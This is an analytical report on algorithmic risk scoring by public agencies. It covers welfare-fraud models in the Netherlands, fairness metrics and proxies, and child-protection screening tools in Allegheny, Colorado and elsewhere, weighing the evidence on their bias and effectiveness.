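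The measures serve different interests. Equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong. Equal selection rates protect a whole community from being watched more closely than its neighbours, whatever the reason. Equal hit rates serve taxpayers, who want each check to be worthwhile, and claimants, because officials who know that flags on one group are usually wrong may stop taking those flags seriously. The share of errors found matters most when a flag leads to help, because a missed case is then someone who didn't get help they needed.

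DWP's advances model shows much the same pattern for foreign nationals, whom it flagged more often than British people but about as accurately. That accuracy is measured against caseworkers' refusals, so it is a reasonable defence only if those refusals are a reliable record of fraud. If caseworkers refuse foreign nationals more readily, the hit rate will not show it. The evidence is clearer for older claimants and couples, because the model did badly for them even by the measure most favourable to DWP.

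When a flag leads to a check or a suspension, the false positive rate should probably count most, but the agency should publish all the measures. Under European law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the agency can justify it as proportionate. Amnesty International notes that the European Court of Human Rights accepts only "very weighty reasons" when the disadvantage falls along racial lines. The agency must therefore justify a gap in selection rates, and it will need the other figures to do so.

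A test for discrimination needs enough random checks in each group. With 100 checks per group, the office would often miss the difference between error rates of 10% and 5%, but with 500 it would usually detect it. DUO took random samples in 2014 and 2017, but Algorithm Audit found them too small to show whether students from migrant families misused the grant more often than others.

### Past checks and proxies

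All these rates depend on records of who made an error, and those records come from past checks. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in each of two districts with 10,000 claims. Officials distrust one district and check 4,000 claims there, but only 1,000 in the other. They find 200 wrong claims in the first and 50 in the second. If analysts count every unchecked claim as correct, the distrusted district looks four times as risky. Using only the checked claims fixes this, because the error rate is 5% in both samples. This doesn't help if officials in the distrusted district also counted late documents as errors.

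Algorithm Audit found a "magnifying-glass effect" at DUO. The agency checked students with a non-European background more often, so it recorded more misuse among them.

Deleting nationality and ethnicity from the inputs is a sensible start, but proxies for them remain. Algorithm Audit traced the disparity in DUO's case mainly to education level and distance from the parents. Students with a non-European background were more likely to take the lowest vocational courses and to live near their parents. Combinations of inputs can reveal more about origin than single inputs do, so an auditor has to check those as well. If the office also deletes origin from its test data, it can't detect these disparities.

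Rotterdam's model had far more inputs. From 2017 the city used machine learning to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate, with a model built with the consultancy Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and counted 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective opinions of the recipients. Ethnicity and place of birth weren't included, but some of the inputs could stand in for ethnicity, according to the Pulitzer Center. Language skills almost certainly could, since more than half of the city's residents are first- or second-generation migrants.

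van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the bias before it used the model by examining the input categories and their history in Dutch welfare. That seems right for an input like language. It wouldn't have revealed how large the disparity was, or caught a harmless-looking set of facts such as DUO's. An agency should read the list of inputs first, because that costs almost nothing, and run the numbers anyway.

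### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these failures. Its model, Smart Check, was supposed to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to pass to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. More than half of the existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

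The model was carefully designed to use 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and to leave out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and it sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

The training data were a weakness from the start. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half were labelled "investigation worthy". By contrast, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

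Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represented people the system would score, opposed it. The council had up to 15 members, drawn from benefit recipients and interest groups, and the team presented its plans to them in late 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled the council's question as "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to the use of age, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also wanted democratic control over such systems, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project.

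It then ran the model on nearly a year of real applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the first version's results by nationality:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were correct | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applications | 13.7% | 17.7% |

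The model treated foreigners worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the hit rate. Judging from the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the others deserved investigation. Because these rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict.

The city chose the last row as its test because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The choice was defensible, but it made the gap look smaller. On that measure, foreigners were about 30% more likely to be investigated needlessly, compared with 70% more likely when counting only people whose applications were sound.

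To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. Applications with real problems counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The team did the reverse for sound applications. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and error in the data, and the model then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap in hit rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't looked at.

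The arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can still improve on several of them together, for example by getting better at recognising sound applications from foreigners. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far when it says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole.

The pilot on live applications ran in the spring and summer of 2023. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, whereas at first it had done the opposite. Lighthouse Reports found that it also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. But according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appears to have done better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was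 inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on false positives, though "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the rest.

Fewer than 1,600 applications went through the pilot. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size around 15% of the time. The city would have needed about four times as many applications to detect it reliably. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have provided enough.

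In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, stopped Smart Check because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Did fair scoring fail, or did testing work?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the idea was wrong from the beginning. Amsterdam had used every tool the responsible-AI movement recommends, and the result was still biased. He had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that this would be hard to notice. The parents are a good example of this.

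The evidence better fits the other reading, that the city wrote down what would count as success, assessed the results honestly, and stopped before many people were harmed. A lopsided set of 3,400 cases, a threshold that was too low and a small pilot could make any model fail, so we can learn little from Smart Check's failure about whether a better model could pass. It does show that passing a test on old data isn't enough. A more modest version of De Zwart's argument still holds, because a model that can't clearly beat caseworkers offers no benefit to weigh against even a small risk of discrimination.

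The test also covered the caseworkers, which is rare. They wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The city then went back to relying on caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this hard to accept, and he has a point. If a disparity justified stopping the software, the city should not ignore one in the process that replaced it.

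| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on | Nearly 1,600 applications, 2023 | About 30,000 recipients, 2017–2021 | Over 350,000 students, 2012–2023 |
| Inputs | 15 | 315 | 3 |
| Bias test before live use | Yes | No | No |
| Who raised the alarm | The city's own analysts | Outside auditors, then journalists | Lawyers and journalists |
| How it ended | Stopped after the pilot | Paused, then dropped | Apology and 61 million euros in compensation |

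Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city paused the model after government-backed auditors found that some of the data could lead to biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. DUO's designers had relied on experience and "common sense", according to Amnesty International, and the agency didn't properly investigate warnings from its own employees. Amsterdam's half a million euros is small compared with DUO's compensation bill, although DUO could have avoided most of that bill by using group totals from the statistics office.

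It also helps to check how old the claims about such systems are. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. It still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What happens after the score

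Even if a risk score passes every test, the process around it can discriminate. Algorithm Audit followed DUO's 2014 students through that process. Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, and staff selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often. Among students with high-risk scores, the ratio was still 5.5. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and they didn't establish the cause. Work instructions may have contributed, such as one that excluded shared student houses from visits.

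In 2019, when the grant went mainly to vocational students, the same rule was 0.9 times as likely to give a high-risk score to students with a non-European background as to students of Dutch origin. An auditor who tested only the 2019 scores might have approved the rule.

The visits might also have passed a test of hit rates. Staff selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often, but these students were only 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. A smaller share of the visits to them must therefore have found nothing wrong, which suggests a higher hit rate. DUO could have cited this as proof of good targeting. But Algorithm Audit couldn't examine whether the visits themselves were fair, and the law had lowered the standard of proof that DUO had to meet.

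MPs wanted a guarantee that DUO's new system wouldn't discriminate. Eppo Bruins, then education minister, promised scientific validation and periodic independent reviews but said that absolute certainty doesn't exist (Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*). No test could provide that certainty, but the reviews will be more useful if they cover the home visits as well as the risk scores.

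Analysts at Barcelona's public employment agency search a commercial platform for candidates and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but in mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist only 79% as often as men, and women aged 46 to 55 did slightly worse still. American regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign, while European law has no such threshold. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, performs such audits, so she has an interest in concluding that agencies need broad and continuous ones, but these figures support that conclusion.

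The agency's records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Such a complete absence seems more likely to come from a rule or a fault in the data than from thousands of separate decisions. Comparing shortlisted and rejected candidates would not have revealed it, because people in that age group weren't in the pool. The agency also couldn't investigate the search software, because the supplier kept its matching method secret. The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single audit in either year would have been misleading.

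### When there are few places

Scarcity can widen gaps between groups even when the score is unbiased. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show this for agencies that serve the most urgent category first and move down until the money runs out. Suppose 100 people urgently need housing, 80 from group X and 20 from group Y. Another 100 need it less urgently, 20 from X and 80 from Y. If the agency has 200 homes, everybody gets one, but if it has only 100, 80% of X and 20% of Y get one, even though the agency treats everyone in each category alike.

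The agency could give 60 homes to the urgent category and 40 to the other. Then 56% of X and 44% of Y would get a home. This would narrow the gap, but 40 people in urgent need would go without.

*The Accuracy Trap*, a companion paper by Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), finds that a more accurate ranking widens the gap between groups' chances of selection. If one group's average risk is higher by Δ, the ratio between those chances grows roughly as exp(*t* × ρ × Δ), where *t* is the threshold and ρ is the accuracy of the ranking, from 0 to 1. The fewer people an agency can select, the higher the threshold and the stronger the effect of accuracy. Suppose two equally large groups differ in average risk by half a standard deviation. If the agency can select 20% of people, it selects twice as many from the higher-risk group as from the other with a perfect ranking, and 1.4 times as many with an accuracy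 of 0.5. If it can select only 1%, the ratios are 3.9 and 2.0. The ratios are smaller for the less accurate ranking because its random errors lead the agency to select more people from the lower-risk group.

Moon and colleagues found the same tendency in files on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and in American breast cancer records. They made the rankings less accurate by adding random noise to the scores, so their results come from a simulation on real data and don't show what happened to the families or patients. They add that correcting bias in the data can shrink the initial difference between groups, but scarcity and accuracy will magnify any difference that remains.

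Whether the wider gap is a problem depends on what the agency is allocating. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of dying than white patients. If scarce early treatment went to the patients at highest risk, a wider gap would mean that more of it reached people who needed it, and "trap" would be a poor description. If the agency is allocating fraud checks, a wider gap concentrates them on one group as the model improves, and honest members of that group bear the burden. Deliberately making the model worse would be a poor solution. An office that wants to spread the burden can instead use the weighted lottery described in the previous section and tell claimants the odds.

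## Screening families for child protection

An agency can reasonably choose whom to check for fraud by lottery, but none would use a lottery to decide which reports of neglected children to ignore. Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports a year, covering roughly a tenth of the country's children. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and agencies don't have the resources to visit every family (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2025).

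GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one such decision. A relative phoned about a couple with a one-year-old son, saying the house was filthy, both parents were using cocaine and they had left the boy unsupervised. But when the agency sent someone to check, the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and the father had a job, though he said he was using drugs again.

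An investigator would question the parents and inspect their home, and the parents would know they could lose their son. The boy needs protection from neglect, but he would also suffer if the state took him from parents who were coping.

The agency has its own reasons for caution, since a child's death after an ignored report can end careers, while few people outside the family hear about a needless investigation. The feedback staff get is also lopsided. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Before the county introduced a risk score, the workers who screened its calls learned what happened to a family only in the rare cases when a child died or nearly died.

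A risk score could help by giving staff a reason to leave low-risk families alone. It could also make a nervous agency investigate more, since closing a report with a high score would look terrible if the child were later harmed.

### Scoring after a report or from birth

An agency can score families after someone reports a concern, or it can score every family with a young child. Scoring everyone can find children whom nobody has reported, but serious harm is much rarer among all children than among reported ones. In an invented example, an agency uses the same model for both approaches, and each time it flags 60% of the children who will come to serious harm and 16% of the others.

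| | 10,000 newborns | 1,000 reported children |
|---|---|---|
| Will come to serious harm | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,584 | 144 |
| Hit rate | 4% | 29% |

The hit rate is lower only because the outcome is rarer, as in the earlier example of benefit claims. A report also gives the agency a reason to visit that parents can understand, even if they dispute it.

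Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable young children before anyone raised a concern. Its plan, which became widely known in 2018, was a points list that combined records from different public services. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300. The municipality needed an exemption from the usual limits on combining such data, and the plan collapsed after heavy public criticism. Around the same time, thieves stole a municipal laptop holding data on about 20,000 residents, which probably hurt the plan's chances. The list also gave parents a reason to avoid psychiatric treatment, because seeking it would have raised their score.

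New Zealand came closer to a proper test. In 2012 a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built a model for the government that scored young children in families receiving benefits. Of the tenth of children with the highest scores, 48% had a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five. That is a high hit rate for this field, but officials had confirmed no maltreatment for about half of the flagged children. Officials then proposed to score about 60,000 babies born in 2015 and wait two years, without acting on the scores, to see whether the predictions came true. The minister, Anne Tolley, wrote on the proposal that these were "children, not lab rats" and stopped the study.

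Her objection is easy to understand, because researchers would have known which babies had high scores and done nothing for them. But without the study, nobody would do anything for those babies either. Researchers can avoid most of the dilemma by using old records to score children born several years ago, then looking up what happened to them.

Since 2020, Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme has offered support to parents of newborns. A model scores families at birth to decide which are offered the most intensive support. Parents can opt out of the scoring and refuse the help, and the county has promised not to use these scores in child protection investigations. A low hit rate matters much less for this kind of offer than it would have in Gladsaxe.

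Exhausted parents could still easily miss the opt-out among the hospital paperwork. The promise about investigations would be safer in a law, because a future administration could respond to a child's death by dropping a policy.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny's better-known model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, scores families only after someone reports them. The county has used it since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, so the tool affects only the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. These other reports made up 85% of the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, and the county investigated 44% of them.

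The worker first reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. It draws on records about everyone named in the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. The records cover earlier reports and child protection cases, the courts, the jail, other county services and the child's birth. Race isn't an input. Each child in the home gets a score from 1 to 20, and the highest score determines what the worker sees.

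| Result | What the worker sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor agrees to close the report |
| Score of 12 or below and no child aged 6 or under (since October 2019) | A low-risk notice without a number | Close the report, though the worker may choose to investigate |
| Anything else | The number | None |

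Supervisors make the final decision in every case, but the default makes it safer for them to investigate than not to. A supervisor who overrides a high-risk notice has to approve leaving a child in a home that the county's software flagged. If something then happens to the child, whoever reviews the case will look for that approval first. Supervisors take almost no risk by accepting the default, even when it sends an investigator to a family with no problem.

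Neither the investigator who visits the family nor any caseworker who helps them later can see the screening office's score, so a high score can't directly influence what they think of the parents.

### Predicting a decision by the agency

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model actually predicts only whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.

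The developers had good reasons for choosing removal as the target. Abuse often stays hidden, and deaths are too rare to train a model on, while removal is fairly common and a judge has to approve it. Illinois used a commercial system meant to predict death or serious injury. The Chicago Tribune reported in 2017 that the system had rated more than 4,000 children at least 90% likely to suffer one of these outcomes. The state's child protection director said it wasn't predicting the bad cases, and Illinois dropped it.

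But removal is still a decision the state makes. If caseworkers used to remove children from poor families more readily than from rich families with the same problems, the model will rate poor families as more dangerous. A needless removal will also count as a correct prediction. And since the state can only remove children it knows about, the model learns very little from a violent home that nobody has reported.

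As with benefit checks, the score can affect the data for the next model, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation makes removal possible. An investigation may not help a family with a high score, for example if an investigator visited them last month.

Outside evidence can show whether such a score measures anything beyond the agency's habits. A similar tool in Colorado also predicts removal within two years. Grimon and Mills compared its scores with hospital records that its developers didn't have, and found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment. So the score contains information about danger, but the comparison doesn't show that it is equally accurate for rich and poor families.

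The scores are also less certain than they may sound. In Colorado, a child with the highest-risk score, 20, had a 48% chance of being removed from home within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance.

### What changed in Allegheny

Before adopting the tool, Allegheny County was considerably more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after August 2016 to see whether the gap between Black and White children changed. When studying removals from the home, they also used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county always investigated those and the tool couldn't affect them.

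| Gap between Black and White children | Before the tool | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports investigated | 10.9 points | 3.3 points |
| The same, for similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| The same, for scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Share of reports followed by a removal within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

The gap in removals therefore fell by 48%. This estimate is less certain than the others because its margin of error runs from a fall of 3.5 points to no change. A simpler comparison without the abuse reports gives a similar fall of 1.9 points and is much more precise, but other changes in the county around the same time could have caused that fall.

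Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under a contract with the county and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, along with their interests in a company that sells data analysis. Studies by people with no such ties therefore deserve extra weight. Other researchers found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities.

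In the published results, the gap in investigations fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced, then grew again over the following years. It stayed narrower only among the highest-scoring reports, where the default applies. This suggests that the default had more effect than the score, so a county that copied the score without the default might not get the same result.

A racial gap in investigation rates can close because an agency investigates fewer Black families or more White ones, and families would feel very differently about the two. Both seem to have happened in Allegheny. In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate for reports involving Black children fell by about 4 percentage points, while the rate for White children barely changed. Among the highest-scoring reports, however, the county investigated more families of both races than before, and the increase was larger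 for White families.

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that both Black and White children benefited. They count a case as missed if the county closed a report and then removed a child from the family within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Over the same period, investigations that confirmed nothing fell by 18% for both groups. Among abuse reports, which the tool didn't affect, the share that confirmed nothing rose, so the improvement probably wasn't part of a general trend.

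This is encouraging, but a county could cut the measure of missed cases to zero by investigating every family. That measure also relies on removals to show which children were in danger, so it shares the bias of the model's target. The fall in unconfirmed investigations is better evidence, because investigating everyone would have raised that figure.

The county's own summary is out of date. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* relies on earlier research and reports that the tool cut the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports by 83% and the gap in removals after an investigation by 73%. The 2026 study found comparable reductions of 65% and 48%, although it measured removals across all reports.

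### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial can come much closer to ruling out other explanations than a before-and-after comparison can. Grimon and Mills ran one in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Vaithianathan's research centre had built that county's tool too, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the wider research programme that included the trial, although neither is an author.

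Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss the latest reports. A computer randomly assigned each family to one of two groups. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group, and worked without scores, as before, for the other. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers linked their files to statewide hospital records. That link is the best feature of the study, because a hospital visit for an injury doesn't depend on what the child protection agency decides.

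The control group had about 166 hospital admissions for injuries per 1,000 children. Access to the score reduced this by about 34, or 21%. If the score had made no difference, a result at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit does meet the threshold, at 4.6%. The researchers chose the six components before the trial, but not this way of combining them. All six moved in the right direction, which makes a real benefit more likely than the injury figure alone would suggest.

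The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate within each level of risk. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that when teams had a summary of the family's history, they spent more of their discussion on recent changes in the family. If that is right, the tool helped mostly by saving people from searching through old files. A clear one-page summary might provide some of the same benefit without any prediction, but nobody in the trial tested that.

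The findings on race are much weaker. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, that gap disappeared. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the subgroups compared included as few as 23 of them. Grimon and Mills also corrected an earlier version of the paper, in which a software problem had made reductions in the differences in harm between groups appear highly significant. The corrected reductions could be due to chance.

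The trial found no clear effect on removals either, but it was too small to detect even a large one. There is fairly good evidence that the score prevented injuries, but only weak evidence that it reduced racial gaps or kept families together.

### England's tests

The clearest negative result comes from England. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a government-funded research centre, published tests of 32 models using data from four local authorities. The models tried to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. None met the standard the researchers had set in advance. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and when they flagged a child they were wrong six times out of ten. Hackney, a London borough, had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it hadn't delivered the expected benefits.

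The English models look much worse than the American ones partly because researchers describe their results differently. The usual figure for the Colorado tool is 0.76, which means that if we pick one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, the tool gives the first child the higher score 76% of the time. But fewer than half of the children with its top score are later removed, which isn't far from the English hit rate of about 40%. The Colorado developers also had roughly 500,000 past records to learn from, while each English authority had far fewer.

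The English team set its pass mark before it saw the results, and other agencies should do the same. They should also base the mark on how the model will be used. A model that misses four out of five children could still help to fill places on a voluntary parenting course, but it would be dangerous at a hotline if workers assumed that children it didn't flag were safe.

### What staff do with a score

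*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that staff mostly don't follow the score, although supporters and critics of these tools often assume they will. The study used transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports soon after the county introduced a tool like Allegheny's. Only some teams could see the scores, because the meetings were also part of a randomised trial.

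The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away, usually by pointing out that the tool relied too heavily on old records and lacked information about the family's present situation. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score, and no sign that staff objected to the tool on principle.

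The workers' explanations were often reasonable, because a family's history can be years out of date. The Colorado trial also suggests that a score can improve decisions even when workers don't follow it. The two changed decisions could matter a great deal to the families involved, but a few meetings in one county aren't enough to show whether they were right.

Allegheny workers' decisions moved closer to the score after the tool arrived. A technical fault then showed them some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and others which found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This is one of the more reassuring findings about human review, though the fault affected few reports and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Unlike an official who sees only a score, the workers could catch errors because they had read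 the allegation and could look up the same records.

One warning sign was that workers were slightly inclined to defer to the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report, which is where the default applies.

Call screeners in Allegheny have described similar habits in interviews with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. They said they relied on details the tool didn't have and often had to guess why a score was high. They also noticed that the tool estimates what a court might do in the next two years, while they want to know whether a child is safe tonight. Some felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool.

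The workers' independence probably protected some Black families. The Pulitzer Center reports an estimate that if the tool had made every decision, while selecting a similar number of reports, it would have recommended investigating two thirds of the Black children and about half of the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work alone.

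These findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The tool alone would probably produce a wider racial gap than workers who use it, and those workers may still produce a narrower gap than workers without it. The first comparison matters most to an agency under pressure to cut staff. If the agency replaced its workers with the tool, it couldn't rely on Allegheny's results to defend the decision.

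### Poverty, disability and secret scores

Critics say the tool monitors poor people because the county has more data on them. County records include parents' use of public services but not therapy or drug treatment they pay for privately. The county replies that a fair test has to compare the tool with the alternatives, and that the county used no structured risk assessment before 2016. Its staff could already look up the same records but had little guidance on how to use them. This is a good answer to the charge that the tool introduced the problem, but the records are just as skewed toward poor families whether a person or a model uses them.

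Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite recent research suggesting that low income itself increases maltreatment. A high score for a poor family could then be accurate, but money or childcare might help the child more than an investigation would.

The broadest American study partly supports the critics. Eiermann (2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties and found that after agencies adopted predictive tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among children from poorer families. The tools didn't reduce the chance of another confirmed case later, and their effects varied from county to county. Confirmation is another agency decision, so we can't tell whether staff found more real maltreatment in poor families or looked harder for it there.

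The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, analysed the Allegheny tool and found that it gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*. The county has answered that disabled parents may need additional support. That would be a sensible reason to include disability in a model like Hello Baby, which leads to an offer of help, but it is a poor reason to include it in a tool whose highest scores trigger an investigation by default.

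An agency may not need disability data. The Colorado tool leaves out both disability and race, yet it ranks children by risk slightly better than Allegheny's tool did when the county measured it in 2019. The comparison isn't exact, because the Colorado developers had more past cases to train on. Still, an agency that wants to use disability data should first build the model without that data and show how much accuracy it loses.

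The third complaint is that families can't find out their scores. A parent may never learn that a score contributed to the decision to investigate, and so can't challenge a mistake in it. The county responds that the score affects only that first decision. An investigator has to find evidence at the home without knowing the score, and nobody can use it as proof that a parent did something wrong.

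The defence of withholding the score from parents has some merit. If parents could obtain it, lawyers and judges would probably soon see it too, and some might treat it as evidence. But the defence assumes that an investigation is a minor event, and the parents being investigated would disagree. If the county linked a father to the jail record of another man with the same name, the mistake could push the family's score above 17 and lead to an investigation, and the father would have no way of knowing why. The county could solve much of the problem by letting parents see and correct the records behind the score while keeping the score itself out of court. Outsiders need access as well, but the audit of one child-alert model in Latin America remains unpublished.

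### Federal policy in late 2026

The Justice Department reportedly began scrutinising the Allegheny tool in 2023, after the Associated Press raised questions about bias and transparency. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (June 2026) still described only reported scrutiny and mentioned no outcome. Agencies shouldn't treat the lack of a public outcome as approval. The article also repeated the county's reply that the tool appeared to have reduced racial disparities and that staff made the final decisions.

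Oregon stopped using its child protection screening tool and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of worries about racial fairness.

The federal government is encouraging more states to try prediction. A presidential order called "Fostering the Future" told the health department to promote it. The summary in PolicyRisk's *Executive Order Aims to Fix Foster Care System Barriers Now* mentions recruiting foster carers, matching them with children and directing funds, but not screening reports. The department's Administration for Children and Families then went further in its *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), which lists hotline decisions among the uses the agency particularly wants to fund.

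In August 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded 6 million dollars to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, or about 600,000 dollars each. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, the three-year pilots were due to begin on 30 September. Some will score calls to a hotline, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Alex Adams, who runs the agency, says the tools should support decisions and never make them. States without a grant can also ask the federal government to pay half of certain costs, so the tools could spread well beyond these ten places.

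The government claims more for the programme than the evidence supports. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families argues that the tools can divert low-risk families from the system, reducing unnecessary entries into foster care. The Colorado trial found no clear effect on removals, and Allegheny's main result concerns the gap between two groups of children. Neither study shows that prediction reduces the total number of children in care.

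The grant conditions include some useful safeguards. Agencies must keep monitoring their models, check whether the threshold suits local conditions, let professionals override the result, involve families and evaluate what happens. But 600,000 dollars over three years won't buy a large trial in every state, and even 4,681 children were too few to answer the questions about race and removals in Colorado. The agencies that are testing hotline scores could learn much more by randomising access in the same way, counting the same hospital injuries and pooling their results.

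Agencies can't spend the grant on activities related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the ban extends to research on those subjects, as far as the law permits. It's unclear whether comparing results for Black and White families would count. If it does, a state would need other money to check for the racial gaps that led Oregon and California to stop, or to show that its tool had narrowed them, as Allegheny's apparently did. States should get a written answer before they score any families.

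## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the checks that failed

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back childcare benefits that they had already spent. The ruinous debts came mainly from a harsh reading of the law, which officials applied to parents whether or not an algorithm had selected them. Newspapers and academics often blame the algorithm, a risk score that did discriminate against foreigners.

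The benefit dates from 2005 and helps working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on it in 2020. The state covers between a third and 96% of the cost, and parents with the lowest incomes get the largest share. It pays in advance, based on estimates, then calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess.

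This design produces debts even when everyone is honest, and it makes parents responsible for the estimates. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had urged the government to add a hardship clause that would let officials soften decisions that had unreasonable results. The government left the clause out, and parliament passed the law without it.

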